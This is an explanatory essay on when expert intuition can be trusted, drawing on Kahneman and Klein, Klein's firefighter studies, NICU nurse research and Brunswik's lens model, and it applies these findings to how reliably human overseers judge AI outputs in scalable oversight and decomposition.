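# When expert intuition can be trusted, and what that means for overseeing AI

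## What is expert intuition, and why does AI oversight depend on it?

Expert intuition is an experienced person's ability to judge a situation well without being able to say what the judgement rests on. A standard example comes from Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of nurses in neonatal intensive care, which treats premature and very sick newborns. The nurses could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but when asked how, they at first could not say. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust judgements like these. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train and check AI systems partly by asking people whether the systems' work is good, and some of the answers will be as hard to explain as the nurses' were.

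The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein used the nurses as one of their cases in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which examines when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They concluded that the task must have stable regularities and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn them. They called a judgement intuitive if it comes to mind on its own, without awareness of the cues that produced it. A cue is any observable feature of a situation that someone may rely on to make a judgement, knowingly or not.

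Crandall and Getchell-Reiter eventually identified the nurses' cues using cognitive task analysis, a kind of interview that takes an expert back through particular incidents. They used this method because people are poor at explaining their own decisions when asked directly. The interviews revealed cues that were not yet in the medical and nursing literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and used them to build a course for new nurses.

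*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) gives a better idea of what such cues look like, though for another disease. Militello interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the infants who develop it. The early signs include a growing belly, a change of colour, a change in how much the baby moves, and what the results list as the "look of the infant". Most babies in neonatal intensive care show at least one of these signs at some point, so a single sign means little. Experienced nurses responded to combinations. One or two early signs from the gut made them start watching; two or more, together with signs of infection, usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge. Militello found few differences between nurses with about ten years on these wards and nurses with about two, and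 suggested that two years may be enough to learn the pattern. She asked about false alarms and missed cases as well as hunches that came true, but she did not measure how often the nurses were right.

### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in the expert's memory, and that information contains the answer. Intuition, Simon wrote in 1992, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He and William Chase had earlier estimated that a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, enough to find a good move without calculating everything that might follow. On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is ill is recognizing a pattern, as anyone does who notices that a friend looks tired. People can do this without being able to list the cues, just as a small child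 can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how.

This definition takes the mystery out of intuition, but it also implies that people can only recognize what experience has put into their memory. Answers often come to mind for people without real skill too, and Kahneman and Klein stress that these feel no different from skilled intuitions.

Klein's account of how experts act on recognition came from studying firefighters. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about hard incidents they had dealt with. The interviews covered 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what that kind of situation calls for. Officers compared options side by side at fewer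 than 12 per cent of the points. Klein's team had expected commanders to compare two options, a reduced version of the textbook method in which a person lists the options, scores each on several dimensions and takes the one with the highest total. The officers estimated that they decided in under a minute at 116 of 134 points, excluding one enormous fire at an oil pumping station that was more than the local crews could handle.

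The team called the result the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, the commander first notices cues such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot. The commander uses these cues, along with goals and an understanding of what is causing what, to match the situation to a prototype, a general pattern formed from hundreds of earlier fires. The prototype includes expectations about what should happen next and a queue of actions, with the most typical first. The commander takes the first action and, if there is time, imagines carrying it out in this particular building or on this particular casualty. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If it has a fixable flaw, the commander adjusts it. Otherwise, the commander moves on to the next action.

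One rescue shows the whole sequence. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down across the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over, which would endanger her and his crew, and then fastening the harness from behind, which would strain her back, so he rejected it. A rescue strap, the usual second choice, had the same problems, and he could not think of a new way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which has a single buckle and goes on easily from behind. He ordered one brought, having taken less than a minute to decide.

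The belt was too big for her and she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better, but ropes were no longer a main rescue tool and he had not thought of using one. An expert who considers actions one at a time and takes the first that seems workable will decide quickly, but will miss any action that doesn't come to mind.

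Experts also use the expectations that come with a prototype, especially when events violate them. In another incident, an officer led his men into a burning house and put water on what looked like the seat of the fire, but the water didn't have the effect it should have. The house was getting very hot, yet it was very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The seat of the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to the mismatch between what he observed and the pattern he knew.

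The study is much better evidence of how experienced commanders decide than of whether they decide well. Klein's team studied the process and did not assess whether the decisions were correct, though they did come across errors. They relied on recollections, some of them more than five years old. Because the officers seldom saw themselves as choosing anything, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the options that an officer had passed over. Nobody formally tested whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way.

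### Why two traditions disagreed about experts

Researchers in Klein's field, naturalistic decision making, study professionals at work, usually those whose colleagues already regard them as the best. They try to find out what these experts see that novices miss, so they tend to come away impressed. Kahneman's field, heuristics and biases, goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read the book while he was assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted next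 to nothing. Researchers who start from experiences like that look for a formula that beats the expert and expect to find one. Since one camp compares an expert with colleagues and the other with the best available formula, both can be right about the same person. An experienced clinician may judge better than any novice and still do worse than a weighted sum of a few test scores.

### Overseers, decomposition and leaf judgements

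An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's work to train, approve or correct it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the basic arrangement in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. A model produces text, code or actions, human judges say which outputs they prefer, and developers use those preferences to train the model. But the model may know more about the task than the judges do. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

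Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), published by the AI company Anthropic, is concerned with systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The researchers had no such system, so they ran a small stand-in experiment in which people answered exam-style and reading questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. The people did substantially better with this help than they had done unaided, and better than the chatbot did alone. The result is dated because it concerns the models of 2022, but people who get help from AI still have to decide what to believe.

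According to AISI, these methods all aim to turn a hard problem into easier ones that humans can judge reliably. An AI assistant might help the judge, or two strong models might argue opposite sides while the judge decides who won. Decomposition is the most literal version: the overseer splits a hard question into smaller ones, answers those, and combines the answers.

Suppose an AI system writes a long report recommending that a school district adopt a new reading programme. An overseer with no training in education research could split the question "is this recommendation sound?" as follows:

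- Do the studies it cites exist, and did they find what the report attributes to them?
- Are the calculations right?
- Were the children in those studies enough like the children in this district?
- Did the report leave out studies that came out the other way?

A clerk could settle most of the first question and a computer the second, but the third is harder. The overseer can split it again, into age, family income and language spoken at home, and look up the figures for each. Suppose 10 per cent of the children in the studies spoke another language at home, against 25 per cent in the district. Someone has to decide whether that is close enough. The overseer could split this question too, by finding research on how the programme's effect varies with home language, but then someone would have to decide whether that research was relevant. The overseer's time is limited, so at some point a person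 has to look at the evidence and decide whether the match is close enough. This is a leaf judgement, a question at the bottom of a decomposition that someone answers without splitting it further.

Firefighting rules have the same problem. Klein and colleagues point out that a rule such as "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is of little help to anyone who cannot tell when a roof is about to collapse. One officer could tell from how spongy the roof felt under his boots, but inexperienced people cannot use his test because every roof feels spongy to them. Militello's study is an even closer parallel. She used an interview method designed to break nurses' intuition into its parts, and organized the results into a framework for spotting the disease early that includes the item "look of the baby".

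An overseer can try to avoid this in several ways. Some leaves need no human judgement, as when a computer redoes a sum, but someone must still judge that it was the right sum to do. An overseer could hand the leaves to another AI system, but would then need grounds for trusting its answers. Judging the leaves by careful reasoning instead of snap judgement looks more promising, but deliberate thought still works on material that memory supplies automatically. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with anchoring, the pull of a number that a person has just seen. Suppose one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group is asked the same question about $30,000. If both groups then estimate the average price, their estimates can be expected to differ by about $35,000. Everyone is estimating deliberately, but the high figure brings Mercedes and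 BMWs to mind and the low one Volkswagens, so the groups reason from different samples of cars.

So decomposition can change which unexplained judgements an overseer relies on, often for the better, but it cannot remove the need for them. Even when every sub-question is easy, someone has to judge whether the list omits anything important.

### Random and systematic error

The harm bad leaf judgements do depends on the kind of error in them. Random error can lead the same person to judge the same case differently on two occasions for no good reason. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein recount, Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. From each clinician's answers, he worked out how much weight that clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and used those weights in a formula that imitated the clinician. On new cases,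 the formula was almost always more accurate than the person it imitated. It had no extra knowledge, but it avoided the clinician's random error by applying the same weights in the same way every time.

However, if a clinician habitually gave one scale too much weight, the formula would too. This is systematic error, which is error in the same direction each time or across judges. Anchoring is one example, and neglect of base rates is another. Meehl saw clinicians judge a case on its particulars and ignore how common the outcome was.

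Averaging raters' scores reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose each rater's score is *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the true value, *b* is a bias that all the raters share, and *e* is a random error, independent between raters, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average score of *n* raters then has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*. If *b* is 2 points and σ is 3, the expected squared error is 4 + 9 = 13 for one rater, 4 + 1 = 5 for nine, and just over 4 for a thousand. Adding more raters can't reduce it below 4.

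Whether an error counts as systematic therefore depends on what one averages over. Asking one rater the same question ten times removes that rater's inconsistency but none of their quirks. Ten different raters would also remove some of the quirks, provided they err in different directions. AISI asks whether pooling raters' answers, with more weight on the confident ones, would improve the training of AI systems. It probably would for scattered errors, but AISI's list of human failings also includes cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and pooling doesn't remove the ones that raters share. Giving confident answers more weight may not help either, because people are typically quite confident in estimates that an anchor has shifted.

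The difference between random and systematic error matters more when a question is split into many parts. Suppose an overseer scores twenty sub-questions and adds up the scores. If each score is typically off by one point at random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by four or five points. If each score is one point too high, the total is twenty points too high, and averaging it with the totals of nine equally generous overseers doesn't reduce the error.

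## What conditions did Kahneman and Klein set?

Kahneman and Klein derived their conditions from Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings an answer to an expert's mind. For the answer to be reliable, the environment must offer valid cues, meaning cues that go with what the expert is trying to judge. The expert must also have had a chance to learn the connection, and have learned it.

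Someone must be able to specify the cues, at least in principle, even if the expert can't name them. Interviewers did this for the neonatal nurses. If a person has had no opportunity to learn valid cues, Kahneman and Klein attribute a correct intuition to luck.

### Valid cues

Validity is a property of the task environment, so it does not depend on who is doing the task. An environment has high validity if objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the outcomes of possible actions. A nurse who senses an infection in an infant relies on a link between how the infant looks now and how ill it will soon be. A fire commander relies on links between the state of a building and what will happen if the crew goes in.

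Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building gives signs before it collapses. They think it unlikely that any public information predicts how well a particular stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. They call an environment zero-validity if its outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and they consider the future prices of individual stocks close enough to count. They also include long-term political forecasts, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better at them than newspaper readers. Experience cannot produce skilled intuition in such an environment because there is nothing to learn.

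A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. In poker, bridge and warfare, the best move improves the chances of success without guaranteeing it. Suppose a poker player must pay $20 to stay in a hand, the pot already holds $100, and the player has a one in four chance of winning it. On average, the player loses $20 three times out of four and wins $100 the fourth time, a gain of $10 per hand (0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20). Paying is the right decision even though it usually loses. Someone with no skill who guesses whether a stock will beat the market might be right half the time, twice as often as this player wins. Poker differs because the cards and the betting give players stable information about the odds, and players get better at using it.

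Many professional tasks have regularities that are real but weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgements with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the people in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein do not conclude that clinicians are inept, because the formulas were often wrong too and such studies have not found clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used. People normally find simple, valid cues when they have enough experience and rapid feedback. But statistical analysis can also detect relationships too weak for a person to notice, and a formula applies them the same way every time.

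An environment can therefore have enough validity for a useful formula but too little for useful intuition. In lending, for example, few borrowers default, so it is hard to pick out those who will, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with formulas. Machines also do better than people on highly predictable tasks, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. But building a formula requires the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and some assurance that conditions won't soon change. Without these, a weak intuition may be the only guide available.

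### The chance to learn them

An adequate opportunity to learn means prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed depends on the task. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Fire commanders also practice away from fires. They spend years thinking and talking about the job, and probably imagine many more fires than they attend.

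Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, doubts that commanders get enough practice. He reports that Warsaw's most experienced commander had spent 1,256 hours in command, with feedback of middling quality, while he thinks skilled intuition takes tens of thousands. Kahneman and Klein do not require that much. They give the figure of 10,000 hours for chess masters and say people can acquire most skills with less practice. Still, 1,256 hours in command may include very few collapsing floors, and a commander can only learn to recognise a collapse from incidents that involve one. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about firefighters in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpected damage to their heat shielding. The fire follows the same physics as any other, but the crew has had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

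The two conditions are also connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A trader who buys a stock in the morning gets quick, clear feedback by evening on whether the price rose. But if nothing the trader could see in the morning was related to the result, that feedback won't help tomorrow. Some traders will do well by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that they are liable to mistake their luck for skill.

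Kahneman and Klein describe high validity, prolonged practice, and rapid and unequivocal feedback as necessary conditions. They also claim that valid cues and good feedback are sufficient for people with enough talent to develop skill eventually. Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find for themselves, although the others could see that Fischer or Kasparov was right when led through the idea. The Remote Associations Test, which asks for a word that goes with three others, shows the same gap between finding an answer and recognising it. Few people quickly solve "dive, light, rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. An overseer checking the work of a more capable AI system is in much the same position as the weaker grandmasters.

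The claim that these conditions are sufficient for skill is hard to test. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet they often neglected important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Kahneman and Klein count this as a failure to master the environment. But if skill need only develop "eventually", and only in people with enough talent, then hardly any failure could count against the claim. The necessary conditions are more useful, mostly as grounds for rejecting an intuition. People seem to use them that way. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, Collins remarks that he rarely sees applied behavioural scientists refer to Klein's work, and that those who do are typically arguing that some field lacks the conditions for expertise.

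### Where unskilled intuitions come from

People who lack skill at a task still have intuitions about it. According to Kahneman and Klein, these come from memory, just as skilled intuitions do. People will use a skilled response if they have one. Otherwise, something else may come to mind, often through attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a difficult one, usually without noticing.

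Their example is a student called Julie, who is about to graduate and could read fluently at the age of four. When asked for their best guess of her grade point average (the American summary of a student's marks, usually out of 4), most people think of a number immediately. They have judged how precocious Julie was and picked a grade that is about as impressive as reading at four.

This would be correct only if early reading predicted grades perfectly. Suppose reading at four puts Julie 1.6 standard deviations above the average child, roughly in the top 5 per cent, and grades have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Matching gives her 3.1 + 1.6 × 0.4, or about 3.7. A proper prediction first multiplies the 1.6 by the correlation between early reading and grades. If that correlation is 0.3, the best guess is 3.1 + 0.3 × 1.6 × 0.4, or about 3.3. If there is no correlation, the best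 guess is the average, 3.1.

Matching is worse than ignoring the evidence whenever *r*, the correlation between reading and grades, is below 0.5. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, someone who matches has an expected squared error of 2(1 − *r*). Someone who guesses the average every time has an expected squared error of 1, and someone who uses the correlation properly has one of 1 − *r*². With *r* at 0.3, these come to 1.4, 1 and 0.91. Pooling the guesses of people who match doesn't help, because the error is systematic and they will on average overestimate every precocious reader. An overseer who judges whether a report is sound by how well it reads makes the same kind of substitution.

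Anchoring also works through memory, as with the estimates of German car prices. People whom an anchor has influenced confidently deny it.

Careful thought could catch some of these errors, but people often don't stop to think. In a problem that the psychologist Shane Frederick studied, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that first comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones, though checking the answer takes only a few seconds. Kahneman and Klein claim that intuitions from heuristics, the mental shortcuts behind such answers, deserve less trust than intuitions from specific experience, but not that they are always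 wrong.

### Which professions have it

The psychologist James Shanteau had already compared professions in this way. In *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), he argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts do. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields like physics, where the subject matter doesn't change. He thought the two groups had reached different conclusions about experts because they had chosen different fields.

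His review found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau then looked for features of the tasks that separated the two groups:

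| Tasks on which experts do well | Tasks on which experts do poorly |
|---|---|
| The material is static | The material changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about the material | Experts disagree about the material |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Tasks are unique |
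| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available |
| The problem is decomposable | The problem is not decomposable |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Kahneman and Klein point out that this list includes all of their own factors: predictability, amount of experience and good feedback. The other features are at most tendencies. For example, test pilots do well even though the conditions they work in keep changing, and Klein's evidence suggests that fire commanders do too. Some features may also be results of expertise. A field whose experts understand their problems well can build decision aids, so the aids don't show what made the experts good.

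The row about decomposition poses a problem for overseers. They most need unaided judgement when a question can't be broken down any further, and Shanteau associates problems of that kind with poor expert performance. The association is across whole professions, so it doesn't settle any particular case. A livestock judge may judge an animal at a glance and be right. But an overseer who reaches a question that nobody can break down has a reason to be more suspicious of the experts who answer it.

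### Fractionated expertise

The three professions on both of Shanteau's lists led Kahneman and Klein to the idea of fractionated expertise, in which professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, but don't feel where their skill ends. They believe most professional expertise is fractionated. Auditors can be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable (money customers owe a company) but do much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail.

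Unsurprisingly, skill in one field doesn't carry over to an unrelated one. Gigerenzer, in *The Intelligence of Intuition*, gives the example of professional tennis players, who may have excellent intuitions about a forehand and poor ones about investing. Fractionation is harder to see because the expert may be using the same knowledge for both tasks. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but poor at judging whether its stock is underpriced, because that depends on whether the company will do better than the market already expects. The analyst's knowledge of the company helps very little with the second judgment if other investors have it too.

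Kahneman and Klein had different cases in mind. Klein thought of experts who always do the same task, such as fighting fires or diagnosing patients, and sometimes meet an unfamiliar situation. Good experts notice that something is off, as the officer did in the hot, quiet house. Kahneman thought of professionals who use what they know for a new purpose. A psychotherapist or an intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and gain confidence from it. Feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous, so failures in those judgements do little to reduce that confidence.

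Kahneman and Klein reconcile these cases by asking what the expert has to detect. A strange fire breaks a pattern in the outside world, which experts are good at spotting. An unfamiliar question about a familiar company may not look strange. The analyst would have to notice that the answer did not come from skill, and people are not good at noticing this about their own judgements. People in some professions do seem to learn where their competence ends. Engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists typically resist answering questions outside their area, and Kahneman and Klein associate this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

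If expertise is fractionated, a job title or a long career is weak evidence that any one judgement is sound. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) argue that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks they perform, because competence depends on the task. So a doctor overseeing an AI system may be excellent at diagnosis but have no skill at judging whether the system's treatment plan will work over ten years.

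### What they still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein called their 2009 article "a failure to disagree", but in it they reported different hunches about how often intuitions go wrong. They also differed about formulas and other formal methods. When such methods met resistance or worked badly in practice, Kahneman tended to see obstacles to overcome, while Klein saw reasons to doubt the methods. Both liked Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Members can then voice doubts they might otherwise suppress as the group commits to the plan.

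More of their disagreement came out soon afterwards, when Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo interviewed them both for McKinsey Quarterly about the decisions of senior executives. Neither thought that acquisitions or entry into new markets were high-validity decisions. Klein thought they had enough structure for executives to learn something from their intuitions. Kahneman was wary unless the expert had dealt with the same kind of problem many times, as a surgeon has with an operation. He also worried about what an executive might not see, such as a rival who was already ahead with the same product. So the 2009 agreement covers the clear cases, but Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about the many tasks that are somewhat predictable and seldom repeat.

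Even so, Klein told the interviewers that nobody should act on a gut feeling without worrying about it. He said people should treat it as a data point and then deliberately evaluate it, looking for ways to rule options out. Kahneman accepted that people have to follow intuition when they have no time for anything else.

Kahneman and Klein disagreed more sharply about checklists. Klein approved of them for repetitive tasks in high-validity environments, such as a pilot's checks before take-off. He was less keen on them in complex and ambiguous situations, because checklists give steps to take under certain conditions, and people need expertise to tell whether those conditions hold. He and his colleagues had found the same difficulty with rules about collapsing roofs. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in low-validity situations. His checklist would cover how people made the decision,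 including whether the information came from independent sources, where each number came from, and whether the leader's opinion was swaying everyone else. Such a list wouldn't prevent errors, but it might prevent overconfidence. They were partly talking about different lists, and an expert could use Kahneman's without giving up any of the judgement Klein wanted to protect.

The disagreement about timing is harder to resolve. Kahneman advised people to postpone intuition for as long as possible. Buyers who settle early on a price for a company, for example, will give that price too much weight. Klein believed that techniques for avoiding errors sometimes get in the way of insights, and that people need a quick first impression to decide which information is relevant and are overwhelmed without one. Postponing intuition makes most sense when people already know what to look at, and Klein's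 worry applies when working that out is most of the job.

Kahneman stood by his advice. In 2021 he published *Noise*, with Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, about unwanted variability in judgements that should ideally be identical. One example from Econlib is different sentences for similar crimes. The three recommend resisting "premature intuition", according to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. Kahneman also recommended judging each dimension of a problem separately and leaving the overall evaluation to the end, in remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022).

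Kahneman had worked this way since his time in the Israeli army. In *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, he told Annie Duke about an interview for recruits that he thought was still in use 68 years later. Its final score combines six separate ratings with an intuitive one that the interviewer gives at the end. The experience left him sceptical of intuition but convinced that nobody could dismiss it altogether. In AI oversight, his method would be a form of decomposition in which the overseer judges the whole only after answering the parts.

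Klein accepted the 2009 conditions but objected to how Kahneman's field used them. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (2015), he complained that heuristics and biases researchers mostly studied people without experience, tried to debunk experts, and cared much more about errors than insights. He used "insight" to mean a new pattern, whereas intuition uses patterns a person already has. He thought that performance depends on having insights as well as avoiding errors, and that too much effort on errors could be counterproductive.

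Klein wanted to improve intuition by giving people better experience, rather than restrain it. He and his colleagues used tactical decision games, short written scenarios in which something unexpected happens and the player must decide quickly. In one class for Navy pilots, a pilot described losing all electrical power just after taking off at night and still managing to land back on the aircraft carrier. The others kept proposing fixes, then stopping when they realised the wiring made those fixes impossible. They agreed that they had learned more about the electrical system this way than from memorising a diagram. This is the pilots' own opinion, and Klein does not report a test of whether they made better decisions afterwards.

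Both men continued to accept the conditions. Kahneman, in the 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, counted three, probably because he treated practice and feedback separately. He also said that he and Klein "did not really agree", since Klein still admired expert intuition and he was still critical of it. Klein, in *Conversations With Kahneman*, an essay he wrote after Kahneman's death in 2024, called the article's subtitle "somewhat misleading" because they had disagreed all the time. He restated the conditions as a regular situation and practice with accurate, timely feedback on the consequences of decisions. He was most disappointed that researchers on heuristics and biases still paid so little attention to how useful heuristics generally are.

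## How can one tell whether a task is predictable enough?

Kahneman and Klein describe validity as a stable relationship between cues and outcomes, but they don't quantify it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had earlier proposed a model of this relationship, called the lens model, which other researchers turned into a measurement. In the model, the outcome and the judgement depend on the same cues, and the judgement is accurate to the extent that it depends on them in the same way as the outcome does.

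*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) describes a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers and hears the true height from a guide after each guess. The tourist can't see a height in metres but can count floors, compare the building with its neighbours and remember how tall the building at home is. In Brunswik's terms, a cue's ecological validity is its link to the true height, and its utilization is the weight the tourist gives it. The tourist will guess well if they give the most weight to the most valid cues.

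### The lens model equation

To measure any of this, researchers need a set of cases for which they know the cues, a person's judgements and the true outcomes. They fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the judgements. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 connects the two:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

All the terms are correlations:

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. It measures how accurate the person is.
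- R_e, or environmental predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best fits them.
- R_s, or consistency, is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best fits them. It is high if the person uses the cues the same way every time.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the person gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
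- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgements that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the person picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a cue that the researchers left off their list.

The equation comes from splitting the outcome and the judgement into two parts each. In standard units, the outcome is R_e times a weighted sum of the cues plus √(1−R_e²) times a leftover, and the judgement is R_s times its own weighted sum plus √(1−R_s²) times its own leftover. The two sums correlate at G and the two leftovers at C. Neither leftover correlates with any weighted sum of the cues, because the fitted sums already include everything such a sum can explain. Multiplying the outcome by the judgement and averaging therefore leaves only the two terms in the equation.

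R_e measures a task's validity, and researchers can calculate it without collecting any human judgments. It has a large effect on accuracy. Suppose a judge has a G of 0.9 and an R_s of 0.7, and C is zero. In a task with an R_e of 0.8, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. In a task with an R_e of 0.3, it is about 0.19. If the scores followed bell curves and the judge had to pick which of two random cases would turn out higher, the judge would be right about 67 per cent of the time in the first task and 56 per cent in the second, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Training couldn't help much in the second task, because even perfect weights and perfect consistency would raise accuracy only to 0.3.

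Lie detection seems to be a task that isn't predictable enough. People are poor at it, and *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested whether this is because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars don't give off good ones. The cues that make someone seem dishonest overlapped substantially with the cues that go with actual lying, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two of the paper's meta-analyses. A lens model analysis also found very strong matching between them. So people mostly look for the right things, but those things differ too little between liars and truth-tellers. Hartwig and Bond conclude that making liars behave more differently would help more than teaching people which cues are valid.

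A measured R_e covers only the cues the researchers listed. If a study of the neonatal nurses left out how the infant looked, it might find an R_e of 0.3, and the nurses' use of the missing cue would show up in C. With G at 0.9, R_s at 0.7 and C at 0.5, the equation gives an accuracy of 0.19 + 0.34, or 0.53. The nurses would be far more accurate than the measured predictability seemed to allow, because the infants were more predictable than the listed cues suggested.

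### What lens model studies have found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, combined five decades of lens model studies, covering almost 320,000 judgements in 259 task environments from 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions. In the working paper, accuracy averaged 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79, consistency at 0.80 and C at 0.05. A formula that applied each judge's own weights with perfect consistency would have scored 0.64, as one would expect from Goldberg's study of clinicians. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that such formulas were more accurate than the people they modelled, especially when the outcome was objective.

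Across all the environments, people matched the cue weights about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones, and were about as consistent. This fits the example above, in which the judge had the same G and R_s in both tasks. In field studies, however, predictability and consistency correlated at 0.52. So outside the laboratory, people may be less accurate in less predictable environments both because the cues are weaker and because they use the cues less consistently.

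Karelaia and Hogarth also report that predictability explained little of the variation in accuracy, and that matching and consistency explained more. Validity could still matter considerably, because few of the studies can have included tasks as unpredictable as the ones Kahneman and Klein warn about. R_e averaged 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a task with an R_e of 0.3 would be about two and a half standard deviations below the average. About four-fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, and most of those had no more than three cues.

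Experts did no better than novices in these data (0.49 against 0.56, not a statistically significant difference). But the experts' tasks were somewhat less predictable, and their C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts used information missing from the researchers' formulas. With these differences taken into account, experts applied their own rules more consistently than novices did, but their rules matched the environment no better. In studies that gave people a chance to learn, accuracy rose by 0.18 on average over about 100 trials. Feedback about how the cues related to the outcome helped, but learning only the outcome made no detectable difference.

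Kahneman and Klein don't propose a minimum R_e, and no single value would work, because how predictable a task must be depends partly on how many cases people get to learn from. A correlation calculated from *n* cases has a random error of roughly 1/√*n*, so it takes about (2/*r*)² cases to distinguish a true correlation of *r* from chance. That is about 6 cases for a cue that correlates with the outcome at 0.8, 44 at 0.3 and 400 at 0.1. These figures assume perfect records and a single cue. Someone who relies on memory, with several cues changing at once, will need many more. A doctor who sees an unusual disease five times a year could learn a strong sign of it quickly but might never learn a weak one.

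### Is the argument circular?

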